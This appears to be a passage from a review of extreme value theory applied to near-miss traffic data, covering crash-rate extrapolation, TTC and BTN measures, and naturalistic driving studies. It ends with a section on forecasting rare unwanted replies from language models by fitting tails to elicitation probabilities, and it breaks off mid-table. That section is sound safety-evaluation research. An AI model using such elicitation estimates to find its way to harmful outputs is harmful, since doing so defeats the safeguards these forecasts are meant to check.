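A follow-up paper, *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025), uses Argoverse 2 data from 28 sites along one boulevard in Miami, recorded by another company's self-driving cars. The model pools the sites and also includes near misses with curbs and medians. At intersections, the estimated shape parameter was about −0.68 both for near misses between vehicles and for those with curbs or medians. The researchers interpret the negative shape for curbs and medians as a physical and behavioral limit on severity. Under the published parameters,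 the TTC between two vehicles cannot fall below about 1.1 seconds when all covariates are zero, so such an encounter could never become a crash. A higher closing speed moves this limit toward zero, so the estimated crash risk depends heavily on how accurately the model captures the effect of speed.

To test the model, Anis and colleagues held back 30% of the encounters and checked whether it gave higher probabilities to those that turned out to be severe, defined as having a TTC below a limit that they varied from 0.1 to 0.9 seconds. The model ranked a severe encounter above a milder one 89% of the time for vehicles between intersections, and 75% to 82% of the time for the other three groups. But the covariates include the distance and relative speed of the two vehicles at the moment of the smallest TTC. When one car follows another at a steady speed, dividing the distance by the relative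 speed gives the TTC, so part of the model's success comes from being given the quantities that determine the outcome. The ranking also doesn't show whether the probabilities are the right size, since it would be the same if they were all ten times too high. When the researchers compared the predicted and observed numbers of near misses, the model predicted too many of the most severe ones, as in the Waymo study.

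The last step of the procedure, multiplying by the number of near misses, would not give a crash rate for the boulevard either. The Argoverse 2 recordings were chosen to include more unusual and interactive driving than normal traffic does, and the locations in the local crash records are too imprecise to match with the recordings. Anis and colleagues therefore describe their result as a measure of how prone to crashes the extreme encounters are, not as a prediction of recorded crashes.

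## Near-miss measures and how their predictions compare with recorded crashes

An extrapolation from near misses to crashes depends on both the measure of closeness and the formula for the tail. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, requires a measure to vary continuously, so that mild and serious encounters lie on one scale. The measure must also have a definite value at which a crash happens or becomes unavoidable, because the analyst extrapolates to that value. Finally, equal values should mean equal danger in different situations.

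Comparability is the hardest of these to achieve. A time-to-collision (TTC) of one second could be harmless in a queue but an emergency on a highway. The lowest values in a recording may then all come from queues, in which case the fitted tail describes queues. The choice of measure mattered less when Åsljung used the same measures to guide a search in simulation. He suggests that such a search only has to rank scenarios correctly, whereas in an extrapolation the values themselves determine the shape of the tail.

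### How the common measures work

| Measure | Continuous? | Value at a crash | Do equal values mean equal danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Only on a collision course | 0 | No, the danger depends on speed |
| Two-dimensional TTC | Only on a collision course | 0 | No, the danger depends on speed |
| Post-encroachment time (PET) | One value per encounter | 0 | No, an emergency stop can end in a long PET |
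| T2 | Until the first road user has passed | 0 | No, a planned close pass can look like an emergency |
| Brake threat number (BTN) | Yes, for a car ahead in the same lane | 1 or above | More nearly, if the driver is alert |

Ordinary TTC suits a car following another in a straight line. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) uses a two-dimensional version for intersections. This version treats each vehicle as a rectangle and draws lines from the corners in the direction of the relative velocity. The TTC is the shortest distance along these lines to the other rectangle, divided by the relative speed. The lines are straight, so the calculation assumes that a turning car is about to stop turning. If two cars are going to miss each other by 10 cm, their TTC is infinite, although a slight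 change in either car's speed could make it one second.

T2 also covers close passes between road users who are not on a collision course. *Are collision and crossing course surrogate safety indicators transferable?* (Borsos, Farah and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the time until the second road user reaches the point where the two paths cross, calculated until the first has cleared that point. For example, if a left-turning car will clear the point in 1 second and an oncoming car will reach it in 1.5 seconds, they have no TTC, but T2 is 1.5 seconds. T2 falls to 0.5 seconds by the time the turning car clears the point, and this final value is the PET. When the road users are on a collision course, T2 equals TTC.

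PET alone can miss an emergency. If the oncoming driver brakes hard, stops a meter short of the turning car and waits five seconds before driving on, the PET is more than five seconds. A driver who arrived five seconds later and never had to brake would have about the same PET. The smallest T2 during the approach distinguishes the two cases.

The brake threat number compares the braking a driver needs with the braking the car can deliver:

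required braking = braking of the car ahead + (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

BTN = required braking / 9.82 m/s²

At a BTN of 1, only braking at the assumed limit can prevent a crash. Above 1, braking cannot prevent it, although steering might.

### Two cars that TTC and BTN rank differently

Suppose one car rolls toward the car ahead in a queue, closing at 3 m/s with a gap of 3 meters. Another approaches a stationary queue at 20 m/s with 30 meters left. The first has a time to collision (TTC) of 1 second and the second a TTC of 1.5 seconds, so by TTC the first is in more danger. But the first driver needs to brake at only 1.5 m/s², a brake threat number (BTN) of 0.15, while the second needs to brake at 6.7 m/s², a BTN of 0.68.

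When the car ahead is not braking, the required braking equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC. TTC is always zero at impact, but the TTC at which braking can no longer prevent a crash rises with closing speed, from 0.15 seconds at 3 m/s to 1.02 seconds at 20 m/s. Subtracting this threshold from the current TTC gives the time left to start braking. The car in the queue has 0.85 seconds left and the fast car has 0.48 seconds, so the fast car is in more danger by this measure too.

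BTN does not include reaction time. The car in the queue has a BTN too low for most analyses to count it as a near miss, but if its driver looks at a phone for one more second, it will hit the car ahead.

BTN also depends on a prediction. In the example at the start of the report, two cars travel at 20 m/s with 40 meters between them, and the driver ahead brakes at 6 m/s². The formula gives a required braking of 6 m/s² and a BTN of 0.61, but it does not account for the car ahead stopping after 33 meters. The driver behind therefore has 73 meters to stop, which requires braking at only 2.7 m/s², a BTN of 0.28. In simulations of cars cutting in, Åsljung found that a version of BTN calculated afterwards from the actual motion reached the failure level a quarter as often as the predictive version.

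A measure could instead give the probability of a collision over many possible futures. Åsljung explored this but notes that it requires a lot of data on how other road users behave in critical moments. An analyst using it would again need a model of rare behavior.

### The 250,000 km field test

Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2016), in *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared a measure of closeness to a collision with a measure of closeness to an unavoidable collision, and found the second more robust. They used data from part of a field test. They later repeated the comparison on a much larger set of about 250,000 km of crash-free driving by trained test drivers, mainly in Germany and Sweden.

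According to *TRUST-ME* (Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2018), a radar and a camera tracked the vehicles ahead 40 times a second. The researchers kept only peaks at least 30 seconds apart and checked the most extreme ones on video, which left about 130,000 peaks of BTN and 140,000 of TTC. They then fitted the generalized Pareto distribution above several thresholds, some chosen automatically.

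| Measure | Threshold | Estimated distance per rear-end crash | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTN | 0.17 | 3 million km | 1.22 to 8.38 million km |
| BTN | 0.206 | 1.5 million km | Includes 3.85 million km |
| BTN | 0.26 | 5.7 million km | From 0.83 million km |
| BTN | 0.351 | Over 10 billion km | From 2.8 million km |
| TTC | 2.43 to 2.48 seconds | No crash ever | No crash ever |

The TTC fits ruled out rear-end crashes, even at the pessimistic end of the interval. Most of the 1,000 lowest TTC values occurred at speeds below 10 m/s, while almost none of the 1,000 highest BTN values did. The TTC fits therefore mostly describe how closely drivers approach each other in slow traffic.

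TTC can work where speed matters less. In the driving-simulator study of passing maneuvers described in the previous section, TTC predicted the share of head-on crashes well. Nilsson and colleagues explain that a passing driver has a certain time to finish the maneuver, so the same TTC indicates similar danger across passes. They add that Farah and Azevedo (2017), in *Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory*, successfully used covariates to correct for the remaining effect of speed.

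Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, call the BTN estimates for rear-end crashes reasonable in relation to crash statistics. Their reference rate, one crash per 3.85 million km, lies inside every BTN interval in the table. They started from 740 billion km driven in Germany in 2014 and 2.4 million crashes, about 16% of them rear-end collisions, or one rear-end crash per 1.93 million km. They doubled this distance, reasoning that the test car would cause only half of the rear-end crashes it was involved in.

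The doubling appears to be a mistake. The total counts crashes rather than the cars in them, and each rear-end crash normally has one striking car, so 1.93 million km is already the average distance per striking car. The estimates from the three lower BTN thresholds agree with this figure too, but the interval for the highest threshold starts at 2.8 million km and no longer includes it. Rested, trained test drivers may crash less often than average, as the researchers suggest, but the data can't distinguish that explanation from an error in the estimated tail.

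The estimates also differ by a factor of more than 6,000 between thresholds. At the lower thresholds, the fitted curves predict higher peaks than the drivers produced. Recorded values above about 0.4 depart from the curves, and several cluster near 0.55. At the highest threshold, the curve follows the recorded peaks but is fitted to only about 130 of them. Nilsson and colleagues suggest that 0.17 could be a good threshold because the estimate there is close to the crash statistics, but a developer with a new automated car has no crash statistics to guide the choice.

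The BTN value at which a crash occurs is also uncertain. With the published shape and estimate for the 0.17 threshold, lowering it from 1 to 0.8 shortens the predicted distance per crash from 3 million km to about 500,000 km. A BTN of 0.8 corresponds to braking at 7.9 m/s², a plausible limit on a wet road.

Åsljung and Fredriksson (2017) conclude in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* that, with the right near-miss measure, extreme value theory can validate a vehicle's safety with less data than existing methods. One of their calculations uses 176 near misses above a brake threat number (BTN) of 0.337 and gives 95% confidence that the distance per crash exceeds 3.74 million km. Showing the same by driving without a crash would take 11.2 million km, 45 times the distance driven in the field test. The method can replace that extra driving only if the tail keeps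 its fitted form up to a BTN of 1, and the confidence level does not account for the choice of threshold.

### Checks against crashes at particular places

National statistics include so many crashes that chance hardly affects them, but they describe other drivers on other roads. Records from the intersection being studied avoid that problem but contain few crashes, so they leave the true average uncertain. Five recorded crashes are compatible with a true average of 1.6 to 11.7 over the same period, and a single crash with 0.03 to 5.6.

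The first studies also had short recordings. For *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation*, Songchitruksa filmed signalized intersections for eight hours each and measured PETs by hand because automatic video analysis was not accurate enough. His predictions of right-angle crashes had a promising relationship with past crash counts but large variances. In a simulation based partly on the recordings, he found that a few weeks of observation would give intervals as narrow as those from three years of crash counts. If "a few weeks" means three weeks at eight hours a day, the standard errors from a single eight-hour recording are between four and five times as large as those from the longer observation. Nilsson and colleagues say the estimates in his work with Tarko varied so much that the result was difficult to validate.

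*Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* (2014) covers more sites, with even less time at each. The researchers measured PET in 4,189 lane changes on 29 freeway segments, observing each segment for about three hours. Peaks over threshold gave more accurate and reliable estimates than block maxima. But the predicted crash counts had such large variances that the researchers recommend comparing segments by return level, which is the most dangerous PET expected in a given period. Return levels are more robust because they need less extrapolation, but they do not give a crash rate.

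Borsos and colleagues studied left-turning cars that met oncoming traffic in 30 hours of video from one signalized intersection in Minsk. All 792 encounters had a T2 value, but only 194 had a TTC. The others often lacked one because the turning car had stopped to wait. Over the 11 years before 2010, the intersection had five recorded crashes of this type, about one every 800 days.

| Method | Measure and threshold | Near misses in two days | Predicted days per crash |
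|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks over threshold | TTC below 4 seconds | 48 | 245 |
| Peaks over threshold | T2 below 2 seconds | 130 | 28 |
| Block maxima | TTC below 3.5 to 5 seconds | 31 to 100 | 0.9 to 4.9 |
| Block maxima | T2 below 2 to 3.5 seconds | 130 to 443 | 1.6 to 2.7 |

The block-maxima predictions, from fits that again treat each encounter as its own block, are at least 160 times too high. The best prediction, one crash every 245 days, comes from TTC with peaks over threshold, but it is very uncertain. With the shape parameter at the upper end of its 95% interval and a typical change in the scale, the fit predicts a crash about every eight days. At the lower end, it predicts that no crash will ever happen. The T2 prediction is about as uncertain, ranging from one crash every five days to none. The recorded crashes therefore can't show that TTC is the better measure here.

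Borsos and colleagues also conclude that the two measures are transferable, because a stricter threshold for T2 gives the same crash probability as a looser one for TTC. But they matched the thresholds using block maxima, so the probabilities are far too high for both measures.

All the recorded crashes at the Minsk intersection involved only property damage, the kind drivers are least likely to report. The TTC prediction would be exactly right if the police had recorded 31% of crashes, and the T2 prediction if they had recorded only 3.5%. Nilsson and colleagues cite American estimates that 29% or 55% of crashes go unreported, which would make the true rate 1.4 or 2.2 times the recorded rate. Underreporting could therefore explain a prediction that is moderately too high, but not one that is too low.

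Nilsson and colleagues describe two other comparisons, one in which the prediction was too high and one in which it was too low. A study of a road segment predicted about 12 departures from the road a year, but departures led to 1.8 crashes a year. Some drivers who leave the road recover without a crash, so the true error may be smaller than this sevenfold difference. A study of rear-end crashes in 100 instrumented cars had 14 collisions for comparison, and its prediction from TTC was 175 times too low. Only 29 near misses had usable radar data, and selection bias probably contributed to the error.

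### Near misses from a learned traffic simulator

Near misses can be filmed only on roads that already exist. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether simulated near misses could replace filmed ones. They studied five signalized intersections in Leeds, England, using a commercial model trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic in 19 countries, which they did not calibrate to those intersections. They simulated the morning peak hour five times for each intersection, in ten-second segments. One simulated hour took about ten hours to compute.

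They applied peaks over threshold to the two-dimensional TTC in two ways. They fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the five predictions, and they also fitted all five hours together. They compared the predictions with three years of police-reported crashes between vehicles. The table's predictions for intersection a are calculated from the average errors they report.

| Intersection | Crashes in 3 years | Recorded per year (95% interval) | Predicted per year, separate fits | Predicted per year, joint fit |
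|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1.00 (0.21 to 2.92) | About 1 | 0.7 or 1.3 |
| b | 3 | 1.00 (0.21 to 2.92) | 1.79 | 0.01 |
| c | 2 | 0.67 (0.08 to 2.41) | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| d | 8 | 2.67 (1.15 to 5.25) | 4.25 | 2.11 |
| e | 1 | 0.33 (0.01 to 1.86) | 0.49 | 0.04 |

The separate fits fall inside all five intervals and the joint fits inside three. But the intervals are so wide that a guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every intersection would also fall inside all five. A guess of one crash a year everywhere has an average error of 0.53, smaller than the 0.61 of the separate fits and the 0.56 of the joint ones. Both versions correctly identify intersection d as the most dangerous, so the predictions do contain some information. Adding the sites together gives a stricter test. The 17 crashes in three years give an interval of 3.3 to 9.1 a year for the true total, and the separate fits predict about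 7.8.

The separate fits do better, which is odd because each uses only a fifth of the data. At intersection b, they predict about 180 times as many crashes as the joint fit. Predicted crash rates rise steeply with the shape parameter, so a single hour with a high shape estimate can dominate an average of five. Part of the apparent accuracy may therefore come from noise that raises predictions that would otherwise be too low.

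The conversion to crashes per year also has a problem. Liu and colleagues multiply the crash probability by the number of hours in a year and divide by the hours simulated. In a peaks-over-threshold model, that probability applies to one near miss, so the formula should also multiply by the number of near misses. Without this factor, the published parameters of the joint fit for intersection d give about six crashes a year, more than the reported 2.11. With 50 near misses in the five simulated hours, they would give about 300. The formula also treats every hour of the year as a morning peak. If the peak hour carries 8% of a day's traffic, this roughly doubles the prediction, far too little to offset the missing factor. If Liu and colleagues used the formula as printed, the agreement with crash records is largely a coincidence.

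They also ran the rule-based Wiedemann model with its default settings. At four intersections, its near misses gave shape parameters below −1, where the usual fitting method is invalid, and at the fifth they gave a prediction of zero crashes. Another rule-based model did no better. Earlier studies had obtained useful predictions from the Wiedemann model after calibrating it to recorded traffic at the site, which a planner can't do for an intersection that hasn't been built.

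The learned model's own crashes also test the extrapolation. In five simulated hours, the model produced 27 crashes at intersection d, one at c and none at the other three. At that rate, intersection d would have 47,304 crashes a year. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model produces realistic near misses but unrealistic crashes. But extreme value theory is supposed to predict crashes in the same traffic that the near misses came from, and at intersection d it predicted between two and four a year. For the simulated traffic, that is too low by a factor of more than 10,000. The simulated crashes probably came from faults in the model that had little effect on its near misses. On real roads, too, an extrapolation from near misses would miss crashes with such a separate cause.

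## Whether near misses and crashes are the same kind of event

The argument for extrapolating from near misses to crashes has four premises:

1. Near misses and crashes lie on one scale of severity.
2. The same causes act all along the scale, so a crash is a near miss that went a little further.
3. The recorded near misses are a fair sample of all near misses.
4. Conditions stay the same between the recording and the period the prediction covers.

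If all four premises hold, the tail that an analyst fits to near misses continues past the crash point and gives the crash rate. EVT supplies the mathematical form of the tail, but it doesn't establish the premises, which are claims about traffic.

### One scale of severity

The idea of such a scale predates its use with EVT. As Davis, Hourdos and Xiong recount in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, Heinrich conjectured in 1959 that industrial accidents of different severity occur in stable proportions, with near misses the most common and deaths the rarest. If this held for traffic, a count of near misses would give the number of crashes. But studies in the 1980s found that crashes sometimes rose with the number of near misses, sometimes fell and sometimes showed no relation to it.

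The ratio of near-crashes to crashes also differs between types of crash. Bärgman, Zhao and Flannagan (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations Using Surrogates for Safety Impact Assessment*, estimate that the SHRP 2 recordings contain about 115 near-crashes for each severe rear-end crash, but only about 16 for each severe crash in which a car turns across another's path. Suppose human drivers have ten severe crashes of each type, and therefore 1,150 rear-end near-crashes and 160 turning ones. If an automated car halves the rear-end crashes and near-crashes and doubles the turning ones, total near-crashes fall by 32%, from 1,310 to 895, while severe crashes rise from 20 to 25.

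Bärgman, Zhao and Flannagan recommend a separate multiplier for each type of crash. This avoids mixing types, but some types have few near misses to multiply. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) analyzes the 100-Car Study, which recorded about 100 cars for a year. The study's data include 380 near-crashes and 15 crashes with a vehicle ahead, but only six near-crashes and nine crashes with objects in the road.

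### Drivers who brake late and drivers who are asleep

Even crashes of one type can happen in different ways. Suppose all crashes are rear-end crashes. Attentive drivers often brake late but hard. They have 10,000 near misses per million miles, each with a TTC below 1.5 seconds. The amount by which TTC falls below 1.5 seconds follows an exponential distribution with a scale of 0.15 seconds, so one near miss in 22,000 is a crash.

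A few other drivers fall asleep behind a car that is slowing down. Per million miles, this leads to two crashes and 0.2 near misses, in which the car ahead happens to turn off the road just in time.

| Drivers | Near misses per million miles | Crashes per million miles | Crashes that EVT predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Asleep | 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | 2.45 | 0.45 |

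An analyst who records a million miles will probably have no near misses by sleeping drivers. The fit gives about 0.45 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 1, far below the true rate of 2.45. The estimate is also a poor guide to remedies. If attentive drivers had half as many near misses, the estimate would halve, but crashes would fall by only 9%. An alarm that kept every driver awake would prevent 82% of crashes but leave the estimate unchanged.

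EVT applies only above a high enough threshold, and 1.5 seconds was not strict enough. But a stricter threshold doesn't help much. In the example, sleeping drivers account for half of the events only when the TTC is below about 0.22 seconds. Collecting 100 events that extreme would take about 25 million miles of driving, and the recording would contain some 60 crashes, enough to estimate the crash rate by counting them.

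Another reply is to record the cause of each event, for example with a camera on the driver's face, and fit each group separately. But sleeping drivers have one near miss every five million miles, so their group would have almost no data to fit. A crash-causation simulation could work without those near misses if we knew how often drivers fall asleep.

Davis and colleagues express the problem as a formula:

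P(crash) = P(crash | normal driving) × P(normal driving) + P(crash | close call) × P(close call)

Recordings of normal driving determine only the first product. Davis and colleagues cite a 1996 analysis by Campbell and colleagues, who fitted extreme value distributions to following distance, time to collision and available reaction time in instrumented cars. All three fits gave crashes a probability of zero. Campbell and colleagues warned that the method is valid only if crashes and ordinary driving come from the same distribution.

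### Whether the causes differ in real traffic

The 100-Car Study suggests that real traffic contains a group like the sleeping drivers. Guo and colleagues found that drivers in conflicts with a vehicle ahead did not react in nine of 14 crashes, but reacted in all 377 near-crashes.

They do not regard this as evidence of different causes. In their view, the causes are the factors that set off an event, such as drowsiness, and the driver's reaction only determines how the event ends. This distinction makes sense in a search for risk factors, but the reaction matters a great deal for extrapolation because it determines how many near misses become crashes. Drivers reacted in every near-crash partly because the study counted an event as a near-crash only if it required a rapid evasive maneuver.

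Guo and colleagues found no contributing factor that appeared only in crashes. But they examined each factor separately, so they would have missed a combination, such as drowsiness and a stopped car ahead, that nearly always ends in a crash.

They also calculated odds ratios, which compare the odds that a factor is present in an event with the odds that it is present in ordinary driving. Adding near-crashes to the data lowered the odds ratio for all five factors. The odds ratios would not have changed if the ratio of near-crashes to crashes had been the same with and without each factor.

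| Factor | Odds ratio, crashes only | Odds ratio, crashes and near-crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 7.12 | 4.32 |
| Complex distracting task | 5.58 | 4.29 |
| Road surface not dry | 3.11 | 1.56 |
| Bad weather | 1.79 | 1.12 |
| No daylight | 1.40 | 1.21 |

Drivers were drowsy in 20% of crashes, 13% of near-crashes and 3% of ordinary driving. With only 69 crashes, the difference in drowsiness between crashes and near-crashes could be due to chance (p is about 0.08), but the difference in road surface is much less likely to be (p is about 0.009). Guo and colleagues treat the odds ratio for crashes and near-crashes combined as a lower bound on the true risk, so a factor that looks dangerous in the combined data probably is. This doesn't make a crash-rate estimate safe, because applying the study's average ratio of crashes to near-crashes to drowsy drivers would underestimate their crashes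 by more than a third.

If the same causes act at every level of severity, they should also become more extreme as near misses get closer to a crash. Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud tested this in *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies*, using 29 rear-end near-crashes from the 100-Car Study. They found no link between a low time to collision and either high speed or a long time looking away from the road in a three-second window, with the possible exception of the length of the glance that overlapped with the event. With so few events, they could easily have missed a moderate link.

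*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), a newer Virginia Tech study from the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, is more favorable to near-crashes. Trained raters graded the severity of 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes. The researchers compared these with crashes and ordinary driving, and used machine learning to test which variables predict severity. They conclude that near-crashes are useful for modeling events of moderate and high severity, but leave improving validity for the most extreme crashes to future research. This supports using near-crashes to study what makes driving dangerous, but it doesn't provide the number of crashes per near-crash, and the extreme crashes left unresolved matter most for estimating a rate of fatal crashes.

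### Which near misses get into the data

Even if the causes were the same, the recorded near misses could be a biased sample. In *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, McClafferty and Walker (2024) describe how researchers use software to search the recordings for signs such as hard braking, sudden steering or a short TTC, and then have people review the video. To count as a near-crash, an event must require a rapid evasive maneuver by someone involved. If a sleeping driver drifts past a parked truck with 20 cm to spare and nobody reacts, a search for hard braking will miss the event, even though the driver came closer to crashing than drivers do in most near-crashes.

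The National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014) shows that how researchers search for events strongly affects which events they find. It covers 46 rear-end crashes and 211 near-crashes from SHRP 2. The researchers found almost all of the near-crashes by looking for hard braking, but found the crashes mainly through reports from the study sites and an automatic crash detector. They judge it "unlikely that the events are homogeneous in origin." In about 93% of near-crashes, the driver braked without locking the wheels or braked and steered, while in 17% of crashes the driver did not react. In crashes, the car ahead had more often stopped and the driver's view was more often blocked. Driver age and weather also differed between crashes and near-crashes, but mean speed and traffic density did not differ significantly.

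The 100-Car Study's rear-end events are the clearest case of selection bias. The prediction mentioned earlier that was 175 times too low came from these events. Jonasson and colleagues could use only 29 of 384 near-crashes, and their fit gave a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.09 crashes, while the study recorded 14.

Twelve of the 14 crashes happened in stop-and-go traffic, while the other two and all 29 near-crashes happened at higher speeds. The fit to the near-crashes therefore didn't describe the traffic in which most of the crashes happened. It is fairer to compare the prediction with only the two crashes at higher speeds, but the prediction is still about 25 times too low. The published interval, however, is far too narrow for a fit to 29 values. The fitted shape parameter was −0.096, and a value of +0.03, about one standard error higher, would predict two crashes if the other parameters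 stayed the same. The remaining discrepancy could therefore be due to chance.

In *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson and Rootzén (2014) applied two methods to the same study, and both showed a "severe discrepancy" between rear-end crashes and near-crashes. They conclude, to their surprise, that the rear-end crashes have little relevance for improving traffic safety. Guo and colleagues' figures help explain why. Of the 15 crashes with a vehicle ahead, 11 were not reported to the police, and six of those were only light contacts. The discrepancy is strong evidence that the near-crashes in this study can't predict its rear-end crashes, but much weaker evidence about severe rear-end crashes, because the police recorded only four of the rear-end crashes.

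One way to address the selection problem is to record every encounter instead of searching for hard braking. A roadside camera can do this at one place, and Jonasson and colleagues mention predictions from such recordings that agree somewhat better with crash counts. They conclude that whether near-crashes are a biased sample depends on the study, the vehicles and the type of crash.

### When conditions change

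The ratio of crashes to near misses can also change with conditions. In the 100-Car Study, conflicts with a vehicle ahead led to one crash for every 42 near-crashes on dry roads, but one for every 6.6 on wet, snowy or icy roads. An analyst who recorded only dry days and applied their ratio to a wet winter would underestimate crashes by a factor of about six.

Guo and colleagues report a strong linear relationship between crashes and near-crashes across road surfaces, but their R² of 0.99 is limited evidence because it comes from only four points. One of these, dry roads, has most of both kinds of event because people mostly drive on dry roads. The ratio also differed between surfaces. Dry roads had 654 near-crashes and 51 crashes, or about 13 near-crashes per crash, while snowy roads had four of each.

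Analysts usually account for conditions such as road surface by including them as covariates. This works for conditions that vary within the recording, but a software update can change how a car behaves in every encounter. Near misses recorded with the old version may then no longer apply, and there are no recordings yet of near misses with the new one.

### A crash as an evasive action that was too weak

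A causal account of near misses makes it possible to say more exactly when extrapolation works. Davis and colleagues developed one, which also appeared as *Outline for a causal model of traffic conflicts and crashes* (2011). They divide an event into the situation, such as speeds and distances, and the evasive action, such as how hard the driver brakes. Let n be the weakest braking that would prevent a crash in a given situation, and let x be the driver's actual braking. A crash happens when x is less than n. With braking divided into small steps,

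P(crash) = Σ P(n) × P(x < n | n)

where the sum runs over all levels of required braking. The value of n is a natural measure of severity, because it depends on the situation and not on how the driver responded.

They define a "close encounter" as an event in which the driver braked just hard enough, so that braking one step weaker would have led to a crash. Its probability at level n is P(n) × P(x = n | n). Dividing the probability of a crash at that level by this gives the number of crashes per close encounter:

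P(x < n | n) / P(x = n | n)

Suppose that, in situations that require braking at 6 m/s², 10% of drivers brake less hard and crash, 20% brake at 6 m/s² and have a close encounter, and 70% brake harder. There is then half a crash for each close encounter at this level. Sleeping drivers never brake, so they have crashes but no close encounters, and their number of crashes cannot be estimated from close encounters.

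Davis and colleagues applied the idea to five pairs of cars filmed on Interstate 94. In each pair, the following driver stopped in time. The researchers reconstructed how hard each following driver had to brake, then used a normal distribution based on tests in which people had to brake unexpectedly to calculate the chance that a driver would have braked too weakly. The required braking ranged from 1.9 to 5.2 m/s², and the five probabilities added up to 0.142 expected crashes. The most severe encounter contributed 0.138, and the three mildest contributed nothing.

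The result depends on the assumption that everyone brakes. If 1% of drivers did not react in time, the total would rise by about a third, to 0.19, and even the mildest encounter would have a 1% chance of ending in a crash. Most crashes could then come from mild encounters, because these are much more common than severe ones. This is consistent with the account, in which crashes can come from almost any situation, depending on how drivers respond.

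Some crashes look like more severe versions of near misses. In three rear-end crashes on a congested freeway, the drivers who collided had braked considerably harder than the drivers ahead of or behind them who stopped in time. They crashed because the situation required even harder braking. The nine drivers in the 100-Car Study who did not react at all do not fit this pattern well.

### An automated driver that does not see the obstacle

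An automated car that fails to detect an obstacle does not brake, just as a sleeping driver does not. Suppose the car has 100 near misses from late braking per million miles, 99% fewer than the attentive drivers in the example. With the same distribution of TTC, these near misses lead to 0.0045 crashes per million miles. If the car also hits an undetected obstacle once every two million miles, its true crash rate is about 0.5 per million miles, and extrapolating from the near misses gives an estimate 110 times too low. Better braking makes this error larger because it reduces near misses but does not prevent crashes into undetected obstacles.

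The problem is worse when detection fails completely than when it fails gradually. A car that travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 meters to stop. If it usually detects obstacles at 100 meters, sometimes at 50 and occasionally at 30, the late detections produce near misses, and their distribution contains information about detections at 20 meters, which are too late for the car to stop. If it never recognizes a certain kind of obstacle, such as a truck lying on its side, it can drive without a near miss until it meets one. Such a failure can still end in a near miss if someone else avoids the collision, as when a pedestrian jumps back.

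The record of near misses may also be incomplete. If developers calculate TTC from the car's own list of detected objects, an undetected obstacle has no TTC, and a car that passes it by 20 cm leaves no near miss in the log. With an independent sensor, developers could count every obstacle that the car failed to detect, including the many outside its path, and use the harmless failures as the near misses for crashes caused by failed detection.

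Extrapolation can also overestimate crashes. Suppose a car has an emergency system that prevents eight out of ten crashes by braking at the last moment. Those eight events become near misses with a TTC just above zero. A tail fitted to the new near misses may predict more crashes than before the system was installed, because it does not account for a system that acts just before the crash point. Bärgman, Zhao and Flannagan warn that an automated system's effects on near-crashes and severe crashes can have opposite signs.

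### Learning from crashes that did not happen

Davis and colleagues calculate what would have happened if a driver had braked less hard. A SHRP 2 project that built on their work similarly defines an event as a cause of a crash if both occurred and the crash would not have occurred without that event. Li and colleagues proposed in 2025 to apply such reasoning on a large scale. They would use generative models to create variations of recorded scenes, with a slower reaction or a more slippery road, and estimate how likely each scene was to end in a crash. They would then add near misses with an estimated probability above a threshold to the real crashes in the training data for crash prediction.

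They argue that this makes crash estimates more precise without more crashes. Suppose a simulation of 1,000 near misses gives each a 0.2% chance of having been a crash. The total is two expected crashes, which varies much less between samples than a count of two actual crashes would. But the 0.2% depends on how often drivers react too slowly or brake too weakly. If the behavior model makes slow reactions five times too rare, the total should have been about ten, and adding near misses makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error. To guard against this, Li and colleagues filter the generated scenes to match real crash rates. As with the Michigan roundabout, the resulting match is fitted.

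The threshold could also remove the scenes that matter most. Many sleeping drivers crash in situations that would be harmless to an awake driver, so a model would give each of those scenes a very low crash probability. To include them, the simulation would have to start from ordinary driving as well as near misses, and use a measured rate of drivers falling asleep.

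## Forecasting rare behavior of language models and their users

In traffic, estimating how close a harmless encounter came to a crash takes a model of human behavior. For a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, a developer can directly measure the equivalent, which is the probability that a query produces an unwanted reply. The model draws each word of a reply at random from probabilities it computes, so the developer can calculate the probability of a particular reply, or send the same query thousands of times and count the unwanted replies. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability of an unwanted reply the query's elicitation probability and apply extreme value theory (EVT) to it, with test queries in place of near misses.

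### From test queries to a forecast

Elicitation probabilities are mostly tiny and can't exceed 1, so Jones and colleagues first convert each probability p to a score without limits:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, and one half has +0.37. They then assume that the share S of queries scoring above ψ falls exponentially at the upper end:

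ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. This is the generalized Pareto distribution with its shape parameter fixed at 0. They fit the line to the ten highest scores by least squares. The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(ln n + b)/a, which they convert back to a probability.

Suppose that, on the fitted line, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. From the first threshold to the second, ln p goes from −13.8 to −9.2, so it shrinks in magnitude by a third. Because the line is straight, ln p shrinks by a third of its remaining value with every further tenfold increase in queries.

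| Number of queries | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
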